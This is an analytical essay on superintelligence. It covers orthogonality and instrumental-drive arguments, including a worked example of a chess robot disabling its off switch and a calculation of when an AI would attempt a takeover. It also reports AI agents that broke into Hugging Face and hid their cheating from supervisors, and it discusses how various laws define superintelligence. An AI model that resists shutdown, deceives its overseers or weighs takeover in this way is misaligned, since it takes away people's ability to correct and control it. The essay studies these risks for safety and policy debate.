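Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent's level of intelligence does not determine its final goals. A superintelligence might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, calculating digits of pi or making paperclips.

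A chess program examines possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reversed the scores, the same program would search just as thoroughly for ways to lose.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to any given goal. Legg and Hutter's formula also measures intelligence in this sense. Anyone who thinks intelligence includes good judgement about goals will reject the second premise, but Bostrom can reply that a system without such judgement could still be very powerful.

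Bostrom illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

The thesis also gets some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about right and wrong and still not care. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be excellent at planning without ever forming such beliefs.

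The second premise is only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, that the AI we are likely to build could easily be hostile. This criticism is fair, because developers don't pick goals at random, and a language model acquires its abilities and its apparent values together, from human writing and from later training. How often that process produces harmful goals depends on the training methods, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover. The thesis does rule out the reassuring idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good.

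### Why a chess robot might resist its off switch

In a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess robot could be dangerous (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He predicted that a powerful enough robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources, unless its designers were very careful. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls these behaviours drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a robot would protect itself because it can't play chess once someone has turned it off. Scientific American gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and so has an incentive to disable its own off switch.

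Suppose the chess robot expects to win 100 more games if it stays on, and there is a 30% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. If it does nothing, it can expect 70 wins. If it first disables the switch, which takes the time it would need to win five games, it can expect 95. A robot that chooses whichever action leads to the most wins will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. But it would have no reason to do so if its goal were only to win the current game and its owner would wait until that game was over.

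Bostrom extends the reasoning to a list of things that would help with almost any final goal, including staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, thinking better, having better technology and controlling more resources. Keeping the goal matters because, for example, a machine that calculates pi will produce more digits if its goal stays the same. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do things, such as filing tax returns, without having an urge to do them.

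Modest goals don't necessarily prevent this. A machine told to make 32 paperclips might use spare resources to check that it had made 32, and then check again. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the machine would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had no better use for the resources.

Bostrom also limits the premise by noting that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks cheap technology or whose rivals already control what it needs. He also disagrees with Omohundro, who expects self-improving machines to remove inconsistencies in their preferences and act like the ideal agents of economic theory, because inconsistency is wasteful. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and waste money. Bostrom replies that removing every inconsistency takes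 effort, and that a machine has little reason to make that effort if nobody is exploiting the inconsistencies.

Some critics deny that computers want anything. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that a cunning, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. However, the chess robot only has to compare the likely results of its actions and choose accordingly, which doesn't require feelings.

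Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) raises a better objection, that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the moves it searches. The program cannot represent its off switch, so getting better at chess will not make it protect the switch. The third premise therefore holds only if a system applies instrumental intelligence to a broad picture of the world and has a goal that depends on what happens after a possible shutdown.

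### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the argument is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. They reduce it to the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis. In their view, the first premise concerns general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence. They accept both premises in those senses.

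They then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both claims are about general intelligence, orthogonality looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons. Even someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that other things matter more. A system that exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

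If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control looks doubtful. Game-playing programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their games, but they pose no threat because their reasoning is limited to the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to take account of things outside the game, such as electricity, opponents and off switches. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to widen the frame of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why a system that could widen its frame that far would not also evaluate whether its goal was worth pursuing.

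Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. People who fear superintelligence assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or plan to rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But the same people seem to assume that it could not conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

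Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a standard for comparing goals and that its current goal supplies one. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would usually be the one it already had.

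There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI offers the paperclip maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would then give up its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to believe it. AlphaGo+++ could consider everything on Müller and Cannon's list. But if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better even when it leads to no more wins. A more intelligent system should be less likely to believe this, just as it should be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

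This reply would fail if there were an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to obey. Häggström doubts this but can't rule it out, so he treats it as a reason to lower the estimated risk, not to ignore the risk. Even an objective morality might not protect us. If it required maximizing pleasure, a machine might replace human beings with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them.

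Häggström's argument is stronger, as one of Müller and Cannon's own examples helps to show. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general has a much wider view but is still looking for means to a given end. A machine could likewise learn about off switches, banks and human psychology without questioning its final goal. The distinction between learning such things and questioning the goal isn't arbitrary, because knowledge of the world helps with almost any goal, while adopting a new final goal usually works against the old one.

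The weakest part of Häggström's reply is the assumption that a machine has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, which he admits is a little circular. People often don't know what their final goals are, and AI systems trained on human writing may be similar, so reflection might change their goals. But this would make people safe only if reflection reliably led to goals that are good for them, and people who have thought hard about ethics still disagree about a great deal.

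The dispute matters less in practice than it may seem, because Müller and Cannon still think highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly.

### People and gorillas

People usually support the fourth premise by comparing humans with other animals. In a 2015 radio interview, Bostrom said that intelligence explains human power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us. He mentioned gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without identifying which abilities would give a machine power over people who opposed it.

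A related objection is that human dominance depends on culture, numbers and institutions. A person alone in a forest has no power over a gorilla. For most of our species' history, people lived in small groups and posed little danger to gorillas as a whole. Guns, logging, mining and farming now threaten gorillas, and all of these require inherited knowledge, large populations and organised trade. Human brains have changed far less than human power, so individual intelligence can't explain that power by itself.

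Intelligence is probably still part of the explanation. Gorillas also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have never built up technology. The comparison shows that a difference in mental abilities can eventually produce an enormous difference in power. It also shows that the stronger side can do harm without being hostile, since loggers generally have nothing against gorillas. But it gives no reason to think that a single clever machine would become powerful quickly.

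AI might have culture and numbers from the start, however, because language models learn from much of what people have written and their owners can run thousands of copies. An AI could also use human institutions, for instance by paying people to do physical work. On the other hand, people design AI systems and can examine their inner workings or cut off their electricity, while gorillas have no such control over people. Machines also still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, as Li's remarks about data centres suggest.

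Brock asks how a machine's abilities would turn into power. One answer is that nobody needs to predict the method. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that you can expect a much stronger chess player to win without knowing which moves they will make. But chess players start with equal forces. A grandmaster with only a king and a pawn will usually lose to a competent amateur with a full set of pieces. Similarly, a machine that outthinks its guards may still lose if it starts with few resources and they watch it closely.

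An AI's chance of success also affects whether it would attempt a takeover. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the choice depends on how much the AI expects to gain from conflict compared with cooperation. Suppose cooperation would get it 60% of what it wants, a successful takeover would get it everything, and a failed one would get it nothing. It should attempt a takeover only if it has more than a 60% chance of success. If cooperation offered only 5%, a 6% chance would be enough. People can therefore reduce the risk by strengthening their defences or by giving AI systems more to gain from cooperation.

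The fourth premise thus depends on a machine's resources and on how good it is, relative to an opponent, at things like planning, persuasion and hacking. A machine could be strong enough at these and still be poor at much else.

### Describing the danger without the word

Much of the danger can be described without mentioning intelligence, in terms of what a system can do, what goals it pursues and what it has access to. For example, a system could do great harm if it could exploit software weaknesses faster than people could repair them, pursued a goal its developers had not intended, and had an internet connection and plenty of computing power. If any one of these three conditions were missing, the danger would be much smaller.

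Researchers can investigate each part of the argument separately. They can test hacking ability, study how training shapes goals, and limit a system's access to networks and money. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People could see that this was a problem without deciding whether the agents were superintelligent. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, which delayed the release of Astra, also describes a specific ability.

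Listing dangerous abilities works best for dangers that people can foresee. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to think of plans that wouldn't occur to us, possibly using physical effects that nobody has discovered, and a list can't cover those. The general term "superintelligence" is still useful for describing this worry, although it gives researchers very little guidance on what to test.

### Drexler's services

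K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI will reach superintelligent levels but doubts that it has to be a single agent with its own goals. He describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection could learn to do almost anything. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI without implying a single agent.

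Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes a hypothetical version of Google Translate that could handle complicated puns in hundreds of languages but would still be only a translation app.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the third premise. If a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, it can have the goal of finishing one task in a fixed time with fixed resources. Such a system would gain nothing by acquiring more computers or protecting itself, and trying to do so would make its work worse. The limits have to cover time and resources as well as output. Bostrom's machine had to make only 32 paperclips, but it kept checking them because nothing stopped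 it.

An intelligence explosion could happen in Drexler's model too. Companies would automate one part of AI research after another, and the resulting tools would speed up the development of better tools, without any system needing to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks people overlook this possibility because they confuse the ability to learn with the ability to do things. In a person the two go together, but developers can use a learning program to produce a translator that never learns anything after its release.

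Drexler sees many dangers in this world. Criminals could use the services, armies could use them in destabilising ways, and companies could use them to make addictive products. Someone could also use them to build the kind of agent that Bostrom fears, or a group of services might start to act like an agent without anyone intending it.

Drexler updated his account for language models in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, but its predictions have had mixed success. Much of AI research is now automated through many separate tools and agents, as he expected. But he saw little reason for companies to want autonomous agents that transform themselves, whereas OpenAI is openly trying to build a fully automated AI researcher. Customers often want a result, such as a profitable business, and would rather not divide the work into bounded tasks. Drexler warns that corporations run by AI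 with no aim but profit could create enormous risks. Developers therefore have to keep choosing to bound tasks, often against commercial pressure.

### Does the concept serve the people who build AI?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence is mostly "politics masked as predictions". He notes that people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk warn about AI while racing to build it, and that the warnings make them look like reluctant but indispensable guardians. The warnings also help to justify huge investments and leave decisions to a few people, because anyone who calls for a pause is told that a less careful rival will build superintelligence first.

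O'Sullivan also argues that governments have put more effort into speculative future systems than into current problems. Warehouse software already directs where workers walk and tracks their breaks, and content moderators suffer psychological harm from the material they review. As an example of this imbalance, he cites a US executive order that mentioned workers and civil rights but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models.

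O'Sullivan concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk, and that Bostrom organised scattered fears into a rigorous framework. He mainly objects to what companies and politicians have done with the ideas.

One reply is that the argument is older than the companies. Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control, and Omohundro and Bostrom set out their premises before OpenAI existed. O'Sullivan's own history begins in the 1950s. A claim can also be true even if someone benefits from it. An arms manufacturer benefits from warnings about an invasion, but the warnings may still be correct.

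The four premises also don't imply that Altman should be the one to build superintelligence, or that regulation should be light. Someone who accepts them has good reason to want AI companies restrained. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to demonstrate that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. People who fear superintelligence could support both measures.

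O'Sullivan's criticism is strongest when companies call superintelligence inevitable. The first premise is only that AI *can* come to greatly exceed humans. Whether anyone builds such a system depends on decisions about money, computing power and law, and companies that profit from building it are poor judges of whether those decisions remain open. He has less evidence that concern about future AI draws attention away from present harms. Governments have often neglected warehouse workers for other reasons, and questions about abilities, goals and access also apply to the software that manages those workers.

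### What safety researchers would work on

People who expect one superintelligent agent have different research priorities from people who expect many specialised systems.

| Subject | One superintelligent agent | Many specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Giving it goals that remain good for people as its abilities grow | Limiting each task in time, resources and scope |
| Testing | Finding out whether it would behave differently once it could prevail | Checking each product, and how products behave in combination |
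| Oversight | Helping people check work they can't fully understand | Having independent systems check one another |
| Misuse | Securing one very powerful system and deciding who controls it | Deciding who may use which services |

Testing a single agent is especially hard because good behaviour may be only a means to an end. Bostrom points out that a machine trying to calculate pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more digits, and turn on them as soon as it didn't. Tests can't rule this out if the machine would have no chance of succeeding when it turned on people. Researchers who worry about such a machine therefore want ways to examine its goals directly, and want those goals to be right before it becomes powerful.

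In the world Drexler describes, developers can test a product thoroughly before releasing it, because it does one job and doesn't change itself. He would study how to define bounded tasks, and when a combination of harmless systems might start pursuing goals of its own. He would also train models to predict what people approve of, so that other systems can check their plans against these predictions. Capable services could arrive quickly, so crime, military use and unexpected failures also become more urgent concerns. Drexler still sees a place for research on agents, because people will want systems that plan and act in the world.

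The approaches differ most on whether AI systems can safely supervise one another. Someone who fears a single agent may worry that superintelligent systems would work together against people. Drexler thinks this is easy to prevent if there are many systems with different histories and competing objectives, and that it also helps if they keep no memory from one problem to the next. Suppose each of five critics has a 20% chance of missing a deceptive answer. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. If a company instead uses copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%, however many copies it adds.

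## Superintelligence in laws and public declarations

People who think superintelligence would be dangerous often want to ban it. A ban needs a definition clear enough that a company can tell, before building a system, whether the ban would cover it. Between October 2025 and September 2026, three prominent texts used "superintelligence" to mean three different things: AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything, AI that outperforms humans at most things, and all AI.

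### A one-sentence petition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on October 22, 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

An introductory paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This demanding standard is close to Bostrom's, and no current system meets it. The same paragraph is positive about "innovative AI tools", which would include Microsoft's planned medical superintelligence, even though Microsoft calls it superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened the definition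 to AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", which leaves out the requirement of breadth.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them, and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on another campaign's site. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, 64% of people in the organisers' polling agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

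A longer text would probably have attracted fewer signatories. Hinton and Bannon both signed a sentence that names no regulator, penalty or treaty, and they might not agree on any of those. But the sentence leaves out most of what a government would need to know, including who decides whether the two conditions have been met.

The condition about safety may also be impossible to satisfy. As Bostrom argued, a machine might behave well only while it is too weak to succeed by behaving badly, so tests on weaker systems can't show how a superintelligence would behave. If scientists can't agree that a superintelligence is safe without studying one, and nobody may build one until they agree, the ban is permanent in practice. Many signatories would probably accept that. Others may hope that researchers will learn to examine a system's goals directly, which would give scientists evidence about safety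 before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Scientists would also have to agree on what superintelligence is before they could agree on whether it is safe. Someone who thinks of it as a collection of bounded services, as Drexler does, could judge it safe while a colleague who thinks of it as a single agent judges it lethal, even if the two agree about every particular machine.

Some supporters of a ban describe superintelligence in terms of its danger. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a British lawmaker who called it "a force so uncontrollable" that developing it in the United Kingdom would jeopardize the country's security. If "superintelligence" means uncontrollable AI, then by definition nobody could build it controllably, and the statement's first condition could never be met. The institute avoids this problem by defining superintelligence by performance, which leaves open whether it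 would be safe.

Defining superintelligence by performance creates another problem for a ban on development. A company finds out what a model can do mostly after training it, when the development has already happened. To obey the ban, the company would have to predict the model's abilities before training it or stop well short of the prohibited level.

The institute can fairly reply that it wrote a petition, and that turning the petition into law was a job for legislators. Its stated aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

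### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced such a law on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Their ban would be permanent, without the statement's conditions for lifting it. The bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced AI until the department had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

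The definition changed within those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill text is narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also have a separate test for whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, to which the bill text adds humanity's destruction.

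The change from "match or exceed" to "beats" is important because the earlier wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. Most companies use "AGI" to mean roughly a system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks. Even the later wording is much easier to meet than the institute's statement, since a system could qualify by beating people slightly in 51% of domains while performing very badly in the rest.

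Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Accounts of the bill differ on how it would treat these systems. Casar described a ban, but Stan says that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats the ability to modify one's own functions as a warning sign to monitor. The September 3 documents also differ on systems that can subvert shutdown commands. A press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes them in the ban, while the summary would have the new agency supervise the removal of that ability.

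### Would a current model be illegal?

The answer for the best models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude, differs from clause to clause.

| Clause | Would it cover a leading model? |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks (September 3) | Almost certainly |
| Beats humans in most domains or tasks (September 23) | Probably, if "humans" means typical adults; unclear if it means experts |
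| Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | No good evidence that it would |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably, depending on how much help counts |
| Can deceive humans | Yes |
| Can modify its own functions | Depends on what "functions" means |

A prosecutor relying on the second row would have to show that a model beats people at most tasks. The prosecutor could cite GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of desk work, where graders liked GPT-5.4's work at least as much as a professional's on most tasks. Because that result includes ties, it is better evidence that the model matches professionals than that it beats them. The defence could point to the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list and argue that a model with no lasting memory fails at something most human work requires. Both sides would be choosing the list of domains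 that suits them. The bill says "domains *or* tasks", and a model could beat people in most domains but not at most tasks, or the reverse.

The earlier summary's wording about easy modification would widen the ban further. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's memory features than with standard software. Adding such features is an easy modification, so the higher score would count even if a company sold the model without them.

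Nobody can directly test whether a system meets the clause about destroying humanity. Whether it could do so depends on its access to money and computers and on how well people defend themselves, so the same model might meet the definition one year but not the next. Officials could test some of the abilities involved, such as hacking and long-term planning, but would have to guess what a system could do by combining them.

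The weapons clause is easier to test, and companies already test for it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. However, a chemistry textbook also gives some help, so the clause needs a baseline, such as how far a person gets with only a search engine. The result also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on during testing.

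The deception clause is the easiest to meet. GPT-4.5 usually passed for a person in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, and even ELIZA fooled some of the judges. Read literally, the clause covers almost any chatbot that can play a role. The sponsors presumably mean something worse. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement cited the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the people supervising them. A clause limited to models that deceive their own developers would describe that case much better.

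The phrase "modify its own functions" is also too broad, because it covers harmless programs. Some of the small programs entered in the ARC Prize, for example, adjust their own networks before answering each puzzle.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release supports this objection, because it justifies the ban by listing what existing systems have done, including escaping their developers' control and breaking into other companples' computers. Sanders and Casar could answer that the bill is meant to cover current systems, because if these already deceive their makers, a law that waited for something smarter would come too late. That is a reasonable case for regulating current AI, but it makes "superintelligence" a misleading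 name for what the bill forbids. Casar has also said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs, but read literally, the clause on deception would stop many of the models that medical researchers use.

Some people at AI companies support the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but asked for a more measured approach. Others object to a pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy, but the pause would not depend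 on one. Cappelletti gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### The same word for all AI

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the word a third meaning. The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows.

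The order gives super intelligence the same definition that federal law already gives AI. Section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code defines AI as machine-based systems that can, for objectives that people set, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes spam filters and programs that suggest which film to watch next. Unlike even the loosest definition of superintelligence discussed earlier, which includes pocket calculators, the statutory definition does not require a system to outperform people at anything.

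Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a second reason, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. This objection has some merit, since the Dartmouth proposal did set out to make machines "simulate" intelligence, and a machine that proves theorems no person could prove is doing more than copying. It supports dropping "artificial" but not adding "super", which describes how well a machine thinks and would now apply even to spam filters.

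According to Stanciuc, the order cites only one consultation, a poll of Trump's followers on Truth Social, his social media site. More than 50,000 people voted, and 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence". Trump also posted a two-page document with the signatures of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. These three run companies that are trying to build something much more capable than today's AI. Meta already calls that goal superintelligence, but the companies will need a different term for it if the new usage spreads.

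Agencies soon began using the term. By October 4, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to say whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was November 28, 2026, and it is unclear whether Kratsios has sent Congress anything. If he keeps the present definition under the new name, the term will not indicate how capable a system is, but a narrower definition that requires a system to exceed people would exclude most of what agencies now have to call super intelligence.

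### What happens to the ban

The order has little direct effect on the Sanders–Casar bill, which contains its own definition of "artificial superintelligence". A president cannot amend a statute, and American courts follow a definition that Congress writes into a law even when it departs from ordinary usage, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). If Congress passed the bill, judges would apply its definition, whatever terms the order uses.

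The institute's statement is easier to misread, because its call for a prohibition depends on readers knowing what "superintelligence" means. Someone who learned the word from a federal website could take "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" as a demand to ban software such as spam filters. The 64% who agreed with the statement were answering a question about AI that outperforms all humans. A pollster who asked about "banning superintelligence" after the order would not know whether respondents were thinking of that kind of AI or of the software in their phones.

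If the bill became law while the order stood, the new department would promote the safe use of "super intelligence" and send people to prison for building "artificial superintelligence". Lawyers could distinguish the two terms, but voters and journalists would often confuse them. The confusion would probably help opponents of a ban, who could easily ridicule a proposal to outlaw something the government uses every day.

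Negotiations with other countries could also suffer. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", right after saying the same about AI. A foreign diplomat cannot tell from that whether the United States is racing to sell more software or to build a machine that outthinks everyone.

The serious legal problem would arise if Congress later replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law. Many statutes define AI by citing section 9401. If a future bill restricted "super intelligence" without defining it, the broad meaning might apply, and a judge would have to decide whether Congress had meant to restrict nearly all modern software. Legislators could avoid this by defining the term each time or choosing another word. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the president's move as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing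 term of art". Carnap's remedy for a muddled concept was to split it into several words, but the order does the reverse by taking away a word that people were using for a narrower idea.

### Counting operations and revenue

Other laws avoid having to define intelligence by regulating developers according to how much computing power went into a model and how much money the company makes.

Training computation is usually measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵, operations.

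The Sanders–Casar bill uses this figure for its pause, which would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶. It defines a company above that threshold as a frontier developer, and as a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

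New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two figures and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 had a threshold of $100 million in computing spending, which the final version replaced with a revenue threshold. The change exempts some companies that spend heavily on computing but earn little. Safe Superintelligence, whose only purpose is to build superintelligence, had billions of dollars from investors and no product at the end of 2025. A company like that could meet the original threshold but not the new one.

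A compute threshold is much easier to enforce than a definition of superintelligence. A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, and an inspector can check the developer's chip orders and electricity bills. This clarity matters most for criminal penalties, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't tell ordinary people what it forbids. A threshold of "more than 10²⁵ operations" gives fair warning to someone who risks 20 years in prison, but a definition such as "exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains" arguably does not.

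A large AI company could pass the higher threshold only a few weeks after the lower one. If it had 100,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, and each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and is now obsolete. The pause in the bill would therefore cover models as large as GPT-4, but California's threshold would not.

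### What the numbers miss

Three imaginary developers show how the rules can go wrong. Each has trained only the one model.

| Developer and model | Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | Safety framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, general model, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no revenue, the same model | Yes | No |
| Large company, 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a smaller model that learned most of the same abilities from the first one's answers | No | No |

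The first two models are equally dangerous, and the third is almost as dangerous. Training a small model on a large one's answers, called distillation, is a standard way to make AI cheaper. Specialised systems can also fall below the threshold. A model that only designs proteins or viruses needs far less computing than a chatbot, though it may do more harm if misused. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

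Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth as many in two years, so a developer could build an equally capable model using far less computing than California's threshold. Meanwhile, companies keep buying more chips, so models no longer considered advanced will exceed it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting in 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

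Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the computing a model uses after training. OpenAI raised o3's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by letting it use far more computing on each one. A company could stay under a threshold and make up some of the lost capability by letting its model work longer on each problem, or by running thousands of copies.

### Naming the dangerous abilities

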